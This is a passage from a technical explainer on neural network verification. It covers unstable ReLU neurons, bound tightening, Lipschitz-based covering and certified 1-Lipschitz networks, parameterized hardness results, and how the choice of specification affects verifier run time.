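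They chose instances that the verifiers had solved within one or two minutes, tripled the time limit for the rewritten versions, and took the median of five runs. The table below gives the times for two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, as multiples of the original time. (Nguyen also helped develop NeuralSAT.) MNIST FC contains fully connected digit classifiers, and the last two benchmarks contain convolutional image classifiers.

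| Benchmark | Verifier | Control, mean | More unstable neurons, mean | More unstable neurons, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| ACAS Xu | NeuralSAT | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| MNIST FC | α,β-CROWN | 1.1 | 12.6 | 1.1 |
| MNIST FC | NeuralSAT | 1.1 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| Oval21 | α,β-CROWN | 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Oval21 | NeuralSAT | 1.1 | 9.8 | 2.6 |
| SRI ResNet | α,β-CROWN | 4.1 | 7.2 | 1.1 |
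| SRI ResNet | NeuralSAT | 1.1 | 4.9 | 1.9 |

The extra size alone usually added about 10% to the mean time, while the extra unstable neurons often made it several times longer. The exception is α,β-CROWN on SRI ResNet, where it also timed out on some of the controls for no obvious reason.

The medians are much lower than the means, so a minority of instances accounts for most of the slowdown. Li and Nguyen point out that many of their original instances were trivial, and most of the time on those went into starting the program and loading the network. The harder originals tended to slow down more. Because runs stop at the time limit, the measured slowdown is smaller than the true one. When they reran 55 timed-out instances from the two convolutional benchmarks with a 20-minute limit, only seven finished.

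The effect was small on ACAS Xu, and α,β-CROWN showed none. This is possibly because these networks have only five inputs, so a verifier can split inputs instead of neurons.

These results show that unstable neurons can slow a verifier down even when the function, the specification and the size of the network stay the same. The difficulty of an instance therefore depends partly on how the network computes its function. But the experiment doesn't measure how much each unstable neuron slows verification in an ordinary trained network. The neurons p and q are always in opposite phases, so each pair adds only one independent choice, and trained networks may not contain such pairs.

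Relusplitter has since become a benchmark in the verification contest. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes the first version. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 version has 120 instances on 104 networks, some original and some rewritten.

### Tighter bounds leave fewer neurons unstable

Whether a neuron counts as unstable depends on the network, the region and the bounds the verifier computes. A neuron whose input really ranges from 0.2 to 0.7 is always active, but if the verifier computes a range of −0.3 to 1.2, it has to treat the neuron as unstable. A verifier can therefore reduce U by spending more time computing tighter bounds.

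One way is to adjust the line that bound propagation puts below each unstable ReLU, since h ≥ αz is correct for every slope α between 0 and 1. Let x range from −1 to 1, and let a neuron in the next layer receive

z = ReLU(x) − x/2 + 0.2,

where a stable neuron has passed x on. With slope α, the lower bound on z is 0.2 − |α − ½|. Both α = 0 and α = 1 give −0.3, which leaves the neuron unstable. With α = ½ the bound is 0.2, and the neuron is stable. The best slope varies with the neuron and the bound in question, so α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, both for the bounds on the hidden neurons and for the final bound on the output.

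A slower option is to solve two linear programs for each neuron, one for its lowest and one for its highest input. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) explain in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* why this can be worth the extra time in deep networks, where the width of interval bounds typically grows exponentially with the number of layers.

MIPVerify computes interval bounds first, then solves linear programs only for neurons that might still be unstable, since a better bound on a stable neuron wouldn't simplify the problem. On the faster of the twin networks, it spent 3.44 seconds per image on bounds and 0.08 seconds on the search. When Tjeng and colleagues skipped the interval step, the time for bounds more than doubled, and the search trees were no smaller.

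A verifier can also look for stable neurons again during the search, because each split shrinks the region it has to consider. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriStable, a verifier built around this idea. Its example is a network with four hidden neurons, all unstable under the first bounds. A linear program raises the lower limit of one neuron's input from −0.16 to 0, which proves that the neuron is never inactive and cuts the maximum number of leaves from 16 to 8. After each split, VeriStable tries to prove more neurons stable within that case.

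Duong and colleagues report that VeriStable solved 12 times as many problems as NeuralSAT, the verifier it extends. That figure includes gains from parallel search and restarts, so stabilising neurons doesn't account for all of it.

### What relaxing one neuron at a time loses

For an unstable neuron with known bounds l and u, the triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the graph of the ReLU. No other choice of lines can reduce the error further if the relaxation describes each neuron only by its own input and output. Salman and co-authors named this limit the convex relaxation barrier in 2019. Splitting gets past this barrier because each case has new bounds and smaller triangles.

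Troxell and colleagues use pairs of neurons that make this loss easy to see. Let s range from −2 to 2, and take

h₁ = ReLU(s + 1) and h₂ = ReLU(s − 1).

The first neuron always receives the larger input, so h₁ − h₂ is never negative. But at s = −1 the triangles allow h₁ = 0 and h₂ = ¼, and the lower bound on h₁ − h₂ is −¼. If the network's output is 0.1 + h₁ − h₂ and the specification requires it to stay above zero, the specification holds, but the relaxation can't prove it. Adding the joint inequality h₂ ≤ h₁ raises the lower bound to its true value of 0, and the proof needs no split.

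Troxell and colleagues built 46 instances with many such pairs inside convolutional networks and gave five verifiers ten minutes for each. All the specifications hold, and a person can prove this in one line, but no verifier settled more than 36 of the 46. In another family of 14 instances, the neurons of each pair can't both be inactive, which guarantees that the specification holds. PyRAT settled all 14 and α,β-CROWN 13, but NeuralSAT settled six and Marabou two. How much difficulty such a relationship causes therefore also depends on the verifier.

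Joint relaxations are difficult to choose because there are so many of them. With 546 unstable neurons there are almost 149,000 pairs, and a group of k neurons can have up to 2^k combinations of phases. Few of these groups are likely to matter for a given specification, and every added inequality makes each bound slower to compute.

A tighter bound may also take more time to compute than it saves. The ranges of all the values that feed into a neuron, and not just the range of their weighted sum, can be used to describe the neuron more precisely than the triangle does. According to Plate and colleagues, the researchers who proposed this description proved that it is the tightest possible for one neuron but found no significant gain in speed. Later versions group a neuron's inputs as a compromise between size and tightness, and they did better in some applications.

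Many joint inequalities come from "cuts", which a later section explains. Zhou, Brix and colleagues note in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) that general-purpose solvers are too slow to produce cuts for large networks. They instead derive cuts from what the verifier's search has already shown about groups of neurons.

### Unstable neurons are not all equal

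U seems too crude a measure, because it counts a neuron that barely affects the output the same as one that determines the answer. For example, Tjeng and colleagues also verified a network with 107,496 neurons on the colour images of CIFAR-10. It had 1,906 unstable neurons on average, three and a half times as many as the slower digit classifier, but verification took 15 seconds per image, compared with 136 for the digit classifier. This may be partly because the network misclassifies 73% of the images before they are changed, and such images need no search. The bounds also ruled out about seven of the nine wrong classes.

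The triangle's vertical gap is largest at z = 0, where it equals −lu/(u − l), and this maximum can differ greatly between unstable neurons. A neuron whose input ranges from −2 to 2 has a maximum gap of 1, while one whose input ranges from −0.02 to 2 has a maximum gap of about 0.02, even though each counts as one unstable neuron.

Suppose two networks each have 100 unstable neurons in their only hidden layer, all entering the output with weight −1. If the neurons are of the first kind, the relaxed bound can fall below the true minimum by as much as 100. If they are of the second kind, it can fall below it by at most 2. A specification that holds with a margin of 3 therefore needs no splits in the second network but may need a great many in the first, even though splitting can produce at most 2^100 cases in both.

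Unstable neurons differ in how much splitting them helps, so verification time depends on which one a verifier splits first. Swisa and Katz trained a program to make this choice for the verifier Marabou. Compared with Marabou's built-in rules, the program cut average verification time by 6% to 56%, depending on the setting, with the clearest gains on harder instances.

Troxell and colleagues treat the share of unstable neurons as one of five measures of difficulty. The others are the smallest margin they can find by sampling, the looseness of the interval bounds, the variety of linear behaviour in the region, and the number of inputs to which the margin is sensitive. Across their instances and two older benchmarks, when the margin was sensitive to only a few inputs, the share of unstable neurons had little effect on how often verifiers timed out.

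## What does the continuity of a network give a verifier?

The methods described so far follow individual neurons from layer to layer. Another kind of verifier runs the network on chosen inputs and relies on continuity, the fact that the output can't jump when the input changes slightly. If the output at one input is far from the threshold, the output at every nearby input is on the same side, so a single run determines the side for infinitely many inputs.

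### Covering a region with safe cubes

Let f(x) be the network's output minus the threshold, so the specification holds if f is above zero everywhere in the region. Suppose L is a number such that

|f(x) − f(c)| ≤ L × (distance from c to x)

for all inputs x and c. The smallest such number is the Lipschitz constant of f, and a verifier may safely use any larger number in its place. Here, distance means the largest change to any single input (the maximum norm), so the inputs within distance r of c form a cube with sides of length 2r.

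If f(c) = 3 and L = 2, an input must be at least 1.5 away from c before f can reach zero. In general, every input less than f(c)/L away from c is safe.

To prove the whole specification, the verifier covers the input region with such cubes. Let the region be a box with d inputs and sides of length s, and let the specification hold with margin m. Then f is at least m everywhere, so each evaluation settles a cube with sides of at least 2m/L. Along each side of the box the verifier needs sL/2m cubes, rounded up, so in total it needs about

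(sL/2m)^d evaluations.

The table gives this number for two inputs, for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.

| sL/2m | d = 2 | d = 5 | d = 784 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 32 | 10^236 |
| 10 | 100 | 100,000 | 10^784 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10^10 | 10^1568 |

A computer that evaluated a small network a million times per second would finish the five-input case in the bottom row in under three hours. With 784 inputs, a covering is infeasible unless the first evaluation is enough.

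The number of neurons doesn't appear in the formula, so a network's size affects the number of runs only through L and m. The time each run takes is proportional to the network's size.

Continuity also helps a verifier find counterexamples. If f is −m at some input, every input closer than m/L is a counterexample too. When d is small and m/L is a reasonable fraction of s, a verifier that tries random inputs will probably find one quickly.

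### How good does the constant have to be?

In the three-neuron example from the first section, both inputs range from −1 to 1, and y equals x₁ + x₂ + 3 where h₂ is inactive and 2x₂ + 3 where it is active. In the maximum norm, the Lipschitz constant of a linear formula is the sum of the absolute values of its slopes, which is 2 for both formulas. At the centre (0, 0), y equals 3, and no input is more than 1 away. One evaluation therefore proves that y is at least 3 − 2 = 1, which is the true minimum, whereas the linear relaxation without splitting proved only that y is at least 0.

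But this proof used the exact constant, which came from knowing every linear piece of the network. A verifier usually has only an upper bound on it. The simplest upper bound is the product of the layers' constants. Each of the three neurons has two weights of size 1, so its input changes at most twice as fast as x, and the output layer adds the three neurons. This gives L = 2 × 3 = 6. With this L, the same evaluation proves only that y is at least −3, which is weaker than the −1 from interval bounds.

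| How the verifier gets L | L | What one evaluation proves |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the constants of the layers | 6 | y ≥ −3 |
| The same, without the inactive neuron h₃ | 4 | y ≥ −1 |
| Bound the slope in x₁ and the slope in x₂ separately | 3 | y ≥ 0 |
| Check every linear piece | 2 | y ≥ 1 |

With L = 6, the verifier can still prove "y is at least 0.5" by cutting every undecided square into four and evaluating the network at the centre of each part, but this takes 33 evaluations. Proving "y is at least 0.9" takes 269. If the verifier instead computes the linear relaxation on each square, it needs only 5 squares for the first specification and 17 for the second, because the relaxation is exact wherever h₂ is stable. With the exact constant, the verifier needs one evaluation for either specification.

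The product is too large because it assumes that the change one layer amplifies most is also the change the next layer amplifies most. In a network of ten layers with a constant of 3 each, the product is 59,049, though the true constant may be far smaller. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) calls this estimate overly pessimistic for ordinary networks. Li and colleagues rank it as the loosest verification method they compare, looser even than interval bounds, and find that it usually proves nothing useful unless training has kept the constant small. A verifier can improve on it by computing a constant that is valid only inside the input region, as in the second and third rows of the table.

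Finding the exact Lipschitz constant is itself a hard problem. For a ReLU network, it is the steepest slope among all the linear pieces, and a network can have exponentially many pieces. According to *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese et al., 2026), computing the constant is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, and even approximating it to within any fixed factor is NP-hard for networks with two. So a verifier can't avoid the worst case by first computing the constant and then relying on continuity. The next section covers how this hardness depends on the number of inputs.

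### Choosing where to evaluate

A grid wastes evaluations in places where the output is far above the threshold. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) presents DeepGO, a program that uses the results so far to decide where to evaluate next.

If x₁ is fixed at 0 in the three-neuron network, DeepGO has a single input to search, x₂, which ranges from −1 to 1. The output is 1 at the left end and 4 at the right end. With L = 2, it can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance from either end. Lines falling at this rate from the two ends cross at x₂ = −0.75, at a height of 0.5, so the minimum lies between 0.5 and 1. DeepGO evaluates the network at this x₂ and gets 1.5. This gives a new pair of lines on each side, and both pairs cross at a height of 1. That equals the lowest output found, so the minimum is 1, and the search took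 three evaluations. When the upper and lower bounds don't meet exactly, the search stops once they differ by less than a chosen tolerance.

For two inputs, DeepGO treats the minimum over x₂ as a function of x₁ and searches that function in the same way. Each evaluation in the outer search then requires a complete inner search. If each search took ten evaluations, two inputs would take 100 evaluations and eight would take 100 million. Ruan and colleagues reduce this work by working on all the inner searches together and continuing with the most promising one, but the work still grows exponentially in the worst case. They describe the problem as NP-complete in the number of inputs that vary, whereas for other verifiers the hardness depends on the number of neurons.

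The test of DeepGO used six networks with two inputs each. The times for the other two programs come from an earlier paper by other researchers, who used a more powerful computer.

| Hidden layers | Neurons | Reluplex | SHERLOCK | DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 115 s | 1.9 s | 0.4 s |
| 1 | 200 | 838 s | 2.4 s | 1.0 s |
| 1 | 500 | timeout | 17.8 s | 6.8 s |
| 1 | 500 | timeout | 7.6 s | 5.3 s |
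| 1 | 1,000 | timeout | 478 s | 1.8 s |
| 6 | 250 | timeout | 588 s | 15.1 s |

The largest network was among the quickest for DeepGO to analyze, which is consistent with the covering formula. The six-layer network was the slowest, perhaps because its output is steeper. But these networks have only two inputs, the best case for this method, so the times are weak evidence of how fast it would be on images. On image classifiers with up to 19 layers, Ruan and colleagues let only eight of the 196 pixels vary. For one image of a zero, they found that no change to those eight pixels could push the network's confidence below 74%.

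DeepGO's guarantee also has a gap. To speed up the search, the program replaces L with the steepest slope found so far between neighbouring evaluations, multiplied by a factor slightly above 1. Ruan and colleagues argue that this estimate exceeds the true constant in the limit of infinitely many evaluations, but a real search stops after finitely many. If the output has a narrow, steep dip between two evaluated inputs, the slopes measured so far may all be gentle, and the program may report a minimum that is too high. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same rule. To give a proof, a verifier has to derive its constant from the weights, which leads to the loose estimates described above.

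### Margin and tolerance

In the covering formula, halving the margin doubles sL/2m, which multiplies the number of evaluations by about 4 with two inputs and 32 with five. A large margin also helps verifiers that split on neurons, because they can use loose bounds to rule out cases.

Bunel and colleagues tested this by changing only the margin. They trained small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using a few numbers that summarize the image as input instead of its pixels. The specification limits how far the "odd" score may exceed the "even" score. Raising or lowering this limit makes the specification hold or fail by any chosen amount. They used twelve margins between −10,000 and 10,000 on a network with ten inputs and four layers of 25 neurons. A negative margin means that the specification is violated.

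Specifications with large positive or negative margins were easy, and those with small margins were much harder. All the solvers showed this pattern, whether they split on neurons or inputs, so Bunel and colleagues suggest that the instances with small margins are inherently hard. The network and the region stayed the same, so the number of unstable neurons at the start did too, and the margin must affect the time separately from that number. However, this is a single small network, and a margin of 1,000 is hard to interpret without knowing how widely the network's scores range. When Bunel and colleagues varied the network instead, more inputs and wider layers also slowed the solvers.

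At a margin of zero, a covering may never finish, because the safe cubes can shrink without limit near the lowest output. A verifier can avoid this by permitting a small numerical error. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) proposed this for logic problems about real numbers in general, in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*. The user chooses a tolerance δ above zero, and the program must answer either that the specification holds, or that some input violates it or comes within δ of violating it. If the specification holds with a margin smaller than δ, both answers are correct, and the program may give either.

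Under this rule, the verifier stops and reports an input if it finds f at or below δ there. Otherwise, the surrounding cube with sides of 2δ/L is safe. The verifier therefore needs at most about (sL/2δ)^d evaluations, however small the real margin is. An engineer who wants two aircraft to stay 500 feet apart could demand 510 and set δ to 10 feet, so that if the verifier didn't prove safety, it would still return an input worth examining.

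Gao and colleagues prove that such procedures exist for problems with bounded variables, even if the formulas contain functions such as the sine or solutions of differential equations. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) describes dReal, a solver that is built on this idea and also produces a proof that other software can check. The tolerance guarantees an answer, but finding it may still take a long time. If a computer can evaluate the functions in polynomial time, the problem with a tolerance is in NP, and Bournez and colleagues show that it remains NP-complete for neural networks. A tolerance helps only with instances that are hard because their margin is tiny, and a later section describes hard instances with a large margin.

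### Networks with a constant of 1

Researchers can build a network to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, instead of estimating the constant of a finished network. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, because its constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. Such a network is called 1-Lipschitz.

Most of this work uses Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Brau and colleagues give the certificate for a classifier. If the winning class leads its closest rival by M, the prediction can't change for any input closer than

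M/(L√2).

The √2 appears because one score can fall while the other rises. With L = 1 and a lead of 0.5, the safe radius is about 0.35. For a network of any size, the verifier runs the network once, subtracts two scores and divides. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states the corresponding result for other ways of measuring distance. The certificate is incomplete because when the lead is too small for the radius being checked, that radius may or may not be safe.

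ReLU already has a constant of 1, so the work goes into the weight matrices. Many designs use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to obtain them:

- A penalty during training pulls each matrix towards an orthogonal one, but only gets close, so the constant isn't guaranteed.
- A formula turns unrestricted parameters into a matrix that always meets the limit. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for every square matrix θ.
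- The training algorithm itself moves only from one orthogonal matrix to another.

Dividing an ordinary network's output by its Lipschitz constant would also make the network 1-Lipschitz, but it would shrink the lead by the same factor and leave the safe radius unchanged. The network has to learn large leads while its slopes are limited, so researchers train it with a loss that penalises leads too small to certify the desired radius. Brau and colleagues warn that without such training, the certified radii are correct but close to zero.

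The restriction reduces accuracy. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report some of the best results so far. Instead of using ReLUs, their network takes the absolute value of some of the numbers in each layer and leaves the others unchanged. In the table, an image counts as certified if the network classifies it correctly and the certificate covers the stated Euclidean radius. The 512-million-parameter network was also trained on artificially generated images.

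| Images | Parameters | Correct | Certified, radius 36/255 | Certified, radius 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% | 22.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | not reported |

Classifiers without any guarantee have long exceeded 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 80% on ImageNet. Accuracy falls further as the guaranteed radius grows. When Hu and colleagues trained their ImageNet network for a radius of 1, it classified 41.0% of the images correctly and certified 22.4%. Part of the loss may come from the difficulty of training such networks rather than from the restriction itself, since accuracy kept rising as Hu and colleagues made the networks wider.

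These radii are smaller than they look compared with the specifications in the verification contest, which usually limit the change to each pixel separately. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 2/255, the Euclidean distance is 2/255 × √3072, or about 111/255. Certifying that specification therefore requires a radius slightly larger than the one in the last column.

Some networks have a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the maximum norm instead. Li and colleagues describe a neuron that outputs the largest difference between its inputs and a stored list of numbers, plus a bias. As of August 2022, networks of these neurons held the record on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, with only 40% of the images certified.

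The method also does not cover every architecture. Attention, the part of a transformer that compares all pieces of the input with one another, has no Lipschitz constant over unbounded inputs, because it multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Rounding causes another problem, because two almost identical inputs can produce outputs that differ by a rounding step, and the ratio of that difference to the tiny change in the input can be enormous. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that a network running on a computer is therefore not a Lipschitz function. His verifier uses the Lipschitz constant of the network in exact arithmetic and adds a separate bound on how far rounding can move the outputs. The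 basic check takes milliseconds per input.

### Does continuity explain why verification is fast?

Every ReLU network is continuous, including those that researchers build to prove NP-hardness, so continuity alone can't separate quick instances from slow ones.

If a 3-SAT formula has 100 variables and no solution, and its best assignment makes all clauses but one true, then its one-hidden-layer network meets the specification with a margin of 1. Near the centre of the box, the output has a slope of 1 or −1 in each of the 100 inputs, so the Lipschitz constant is at least 100. The box has sides of length 1, and the covering formula gives at least 50^100 evaluations, or about 10^170. Trying all 2^100 assignments, about 10^30, would be far quicker. A search that uses larger cubes where the output allows it needs fewer evaluations than the covering formula gives, but unless P = NP, no such search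 is quick on every 3-SAT formula.

The networks that imitate a Turing machine are also continuous. Each pass stretches some distances fourfold, so after 20 passes the Lipschitz constant is at least 4^20, about a trillion. A margin of ¼ at one input therefore covers only a tiny region around that input.

Continuity explains why some instances are quick. ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so it is practical for a verifier to cut the region into many thousands of parts, and Ruan and colleagues report that DeepGO was about as fast on those networks as the branch and bound of Bunel and colleagues. Verifying a 1-Lipschitz network with a large lead takes only one evaluation, even with thousands of inputs. In both cases, the specification has to hold with a margin that isn't too small relative to the Lipschitz constant.

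Continuity doesn't explain why verifiers are fast on ordinary image classifiers. On the slower of the two digit classifiers that Tjeng and colleagues compared, the solver needed no branching for at least half of the images. If those verdicts had depended on using continuity to cover a region of the 784-dimensional input space, the first evaluation would have had to cover the whole region. The Lipschitz constants computed layer by layer for ordinary networks are usually much too large for that.

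The solver used the network's near-linearity over a small region, a much stronger property than continuity. If no neuron is unstable, f is exactly linear in the region, and its lowest value in a cube of radius r centred at c is f(c) − Lr, where L is the sum of the absolute slopes at c. The verifier can compute these slopes from the weights, so it gets the exact answer without a search, however many inputs there are. Each unstable neuron adds a range of possible slopes, which can increase the estimate of L until the verifier has to split.

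## How does the specification make an instance easy or hard?

Two instances with the same network can differ in which inputs may vary, how far they may vary, and what condition the output must satisfy. Changing any of these can make a verifier time out on a network it had verified in one second. The effect of the number of varying inputs is the best understood, because there are theorems about it.

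### Counting linear pieces

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches phase where its input z equals 0. If two inputs vary, this happens along a straight line in the plane of inputs, and n lines cut a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 parts. No neuron changes phase inside a part, so the network is linear there, and one linear program finds its worst output. With d inputs the lines become hyperplanes (flat sets with one dimension fewer than the space), and the number of parts grows roughly as n^d. For a hidden layer of 300 neurons, the maximum is:

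| Inputs that vary | Linear pieces, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 301 |
| 2 | 45,151 |
| 3 | 4,500,251 |
| 5 | 2 × 10^10 |
| 300 or more | 2^300, about 2 × 10^90 |

The limit of 2^U leaves for U unstable neurons is therefore far too high when few inputs vary. If 100 neurons in the layer are unstable and two inputs vary, at most 5,051 of the 2^100 activation patterns occur in the region.

A verifier still has to find the patterns that occur without trying all the others. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* uses a known algorithm that enumerates the parts, and concludes that for a fixed number of inputs, verifying a network with one hidden layer takes time polynomial in the number of neurons.

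Each further layer cuts these parts again. Inside each part, the neurons of the second layer are also linear in the input, so they add at most n more hyperplanes and cut the part into roughly n^d smaller ones. A network with k hidden layers of n neurons can therefore have up to roughly n^(kd) pieces. This bound is polynomial in n for fixed k and d, but it can still be very large. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so the bound is 50^30, or about 10^51. The actual number of pieces may be much smaller, but the bound does not show that listing them is feasible.

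Some deep networks avoid the repeated cutting. A two-level lattice network outputs the largest of several minima of linear functions, so it can change from one piece to another only on hyperplanes where two of those functions are equal. N functions give at most N(N − 1)/2 such hyperplanes, and *Bounding the Complexity* obtains a polynomial bound for these networks too. However, rewriting an ordinary deep network in this form can make it exponentially larger.

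### The number of inputs stays in the exponent

For a fixed number of inputs d, both n^d and 2^d × n² are polynomial in n, but with 1,000 neurons and five inputs, the first is 10^15 and the second is 32 million. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm solves it in time of the second form, that is, any function of d multiplied by a fixed power of the instance's size. With such an algorithm, five or ten inputs might be manageable even for very wide networks.

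Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that such an algorithm is unlikely to exist, even for one hidden layer. They show that finding a counterexample is W[1]-hard in d. This means that an algorithm of this form for verification would give one for many other problems for which nobody has found one, such as finding k people in a large crowd who all know one another.

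The proof starts from a version of that problem in which the crowd is divided into k teams and one person must be chosen from each. The network has one input per team. Suppose there are three teams of two people, numbered 1 and 2, 4 and 8, and 13 and 21. The network's output has spikes of height 1 at x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 2, each falling to 0 within ⅛ on either side. It has similar spikes for the other two inputs at their teams' numbers. If persons 1 and 4 know each other, the network adds another spike where x₁ + x₂ = 5. The numbers are chosen so that no two pairs have the same sum, so only persons 1 and 4 add up to 5.

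An input can produce at most three spikes for people and three for acquaintances, so the output reaches 6 if a suitable trio exists and is at most 5 otherwise. A larger crowd needs more neurons, but there is still only one input per team. The 3-SAT construction instead uses one input per variable.

The result also gives a lower bound on running time, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. The exponent must then grow in proportion to d, so listing all the linear pieces is close to the best possible method in the worst case. Froese and colleagues do not settle whether the exponent could be cut by a constant factor, such as half.

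The problem also gets harder as the network gets deeper. With k hidden layers, which Froese and colleagues count as k + 1 layers because they include the output layer, it is W[k]-hard, and the classes W[1], W[2] and so on are believed to be increasingly difficult. Depth and dimension are also multiplied together in the exponent of the running time, and under the same conjecture no algorithm can reduce that product to a sum.

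If the depth is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even with a single input, because the digits of one number can encode several choices and the network can extract them. Given x = 472, the network counts how many of the steps at 100, 200, up to 900 lie at or below x, which gives 4. It then subtracts 400, does the same with the steps at 10, 20, up to 90, and so on. Each step takes two ReLU neurons. Later layers treat 4, 7 and 2 as separate inputs. The paper on fractal gadgets showed that the problem can be hard with one input even when the layers are narrow. Four neurons can cut an interval into five pieces, so k such layers can produce up to 5^k pieces.

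The Lipschitz constant follows the same pattern, since it is the steepest slope among the pieces. According to Froese and colleagues, computing it is W[1]-hard in d for networks with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers, approximating it to within any fixed factor is also W[1]-hard in d. In deep networks with one input, even this approximation is NP-hard.

Input-convex networks are a partial exception. All their weights after the first layer are non-negative, so the output is a convex, bowl-shaped function. Their Lipschitz constant can be computed in polynomial time if distance is the sum of the absolute changes to the inputs. If distance is the largest change to any input (the maximum norm), the computation takes 2^d times a polynomial. For Euclidean distance, Das and colleagues, among others, proved W[1]-hardness even for convex networks.

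These results describe the worst case for d inputs, in which the inputs interact. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies networks whose output is a sum f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, where each term is a separate network with one input. Because the inputs don't interact, the lowest sum is the sum of the lowest terms. If each of 784 pixels can take 256 grey levels, a verifier needs 784 × 256 evaluations, about 200,000, instead of 256^784. With continuous inputs the same question is coNP-hard, since each term can be a deep network. Few image classifiers are additive, but the example shows that many free inputs don't by themselves make an instance hard.

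### When should a verifier split inputs?

A verifier can split the input region or fix the phases of neurons, and which works better depends largely on the number of free inputs. Suppose all d inputs have the same range and a first-layer neuron gives them equal weight. Halving the range of one input then shrinks the range of the neuron's pre-activation z by a fraction 1/(2d). That is 10% for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and 0.016% for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image. To halve the range of z, the verifier has to halve the range of every input, which is feasible for ACAS Xu but not for CIFAR-10.

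Input splitting is attractive for ACAS Xu because the networks have only five inputs, so cutting the range of one input noticeably improves the bounds at many neurons at once. Fixing one neuron removes the relaxation error of only that neuron and perhaps a few others. On images, a single cut barely improves the bounds, while fixing one of a few hundred unstable neurons can help a great deal. As a rule of thumb, a verifier should compare the number of free inputs with the number of unstable neurons that affect the output.

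Equal weights are the least favourable case for cutting. If two or three pixels dominate the output, a verifier can cut only those.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* obtained the four counts of unstable neurons given earlier by letting more and more inputs vary. Its verifier, SABRE, compares two runs of the same network, so the 2,068 neurons are two copies of 1,034. Each row of the table covers 45 instances, and the inputs that could vary were chosen at random.

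| Share of inputs that vary | Unstable neurons, mean | Instances solved | Mean time, share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 17 | 41 | 7% |
| 25% | 36 | 40 | 11% |
| 50% | 83 | 35 | 27% |
| 100% | 406 | 24 | 30% |

The number of unstable neurons rose with the number of inputs, so the test can't separate their effects. This is typical of images, where fixing some pixels may help mainly by making more neurons stable.

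### From thousands of pixels to a few variables

Most image specifications let each pixel change independently, but a camera rarely produces such changes. If the light gets brighter, all the pixels change together. A specification that covers only changes in brightness has one free variable, the change δ, even for an image made up of 3,072 numbers.

This also keeps more neurons stable. For example, a neuron might have weights of 0.5, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.3 on four pixels. If each pixel can change independently by up to 0.1, the neuron's input z can change by up to 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. If all four must change by the same amount, the weights mostly cancel, and z changes by at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

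The verifier benefits only if the specification encodes that the pixels change together. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, point out that replacing the set of brighter images with the smallest box around it causes too many false alarms, because the box also contains images with some pixels brighter and others darker. The usual remedy is to add a layer in front of the network that turns the brightness change δ into an image. The verifier then treats δ as the input and can split its range. The same approach works for contrast, hue, saturation and lightness, with one variable for each.

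In principle, this method works for any source of images that can be written as a network in front of the classifier. If the position and angle of a camera determine the image, a specification about camera motion has at most six free variables. A generative model, which is a network that produces images from a short list of numbers, can likewise represent many road or runway scenes. The extra layers add neurons, though, so the verifier has fewer inputs but a deeper network. The guarantee also covers only images that the added layers can produce, so it doesn't apply to snowy scenes if the generator never produces them.

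### How far may the inputs move?

A larger radius makes more neurons unstable, widens the triangles of neurons that were already unstable, and lowers the minimum output. In the three-neuron example, suppose both inputs range from −r to r and the specification requires y to be at least 1.5. The true minimum of y is 3 − 2r, while interval bounds give 3 − 4r and the linear relaxation gives 3 − 3r.

| Radius r | Does the specification hold? | What settles it |
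|---|---|---|
| up to 0.375 | yes | interval bounds |
| 0.375 to 0.5 | yes | linear relaxation |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | yes | relaxation and one split |
| above 0.75 | no | running the network at (−r, −r) |

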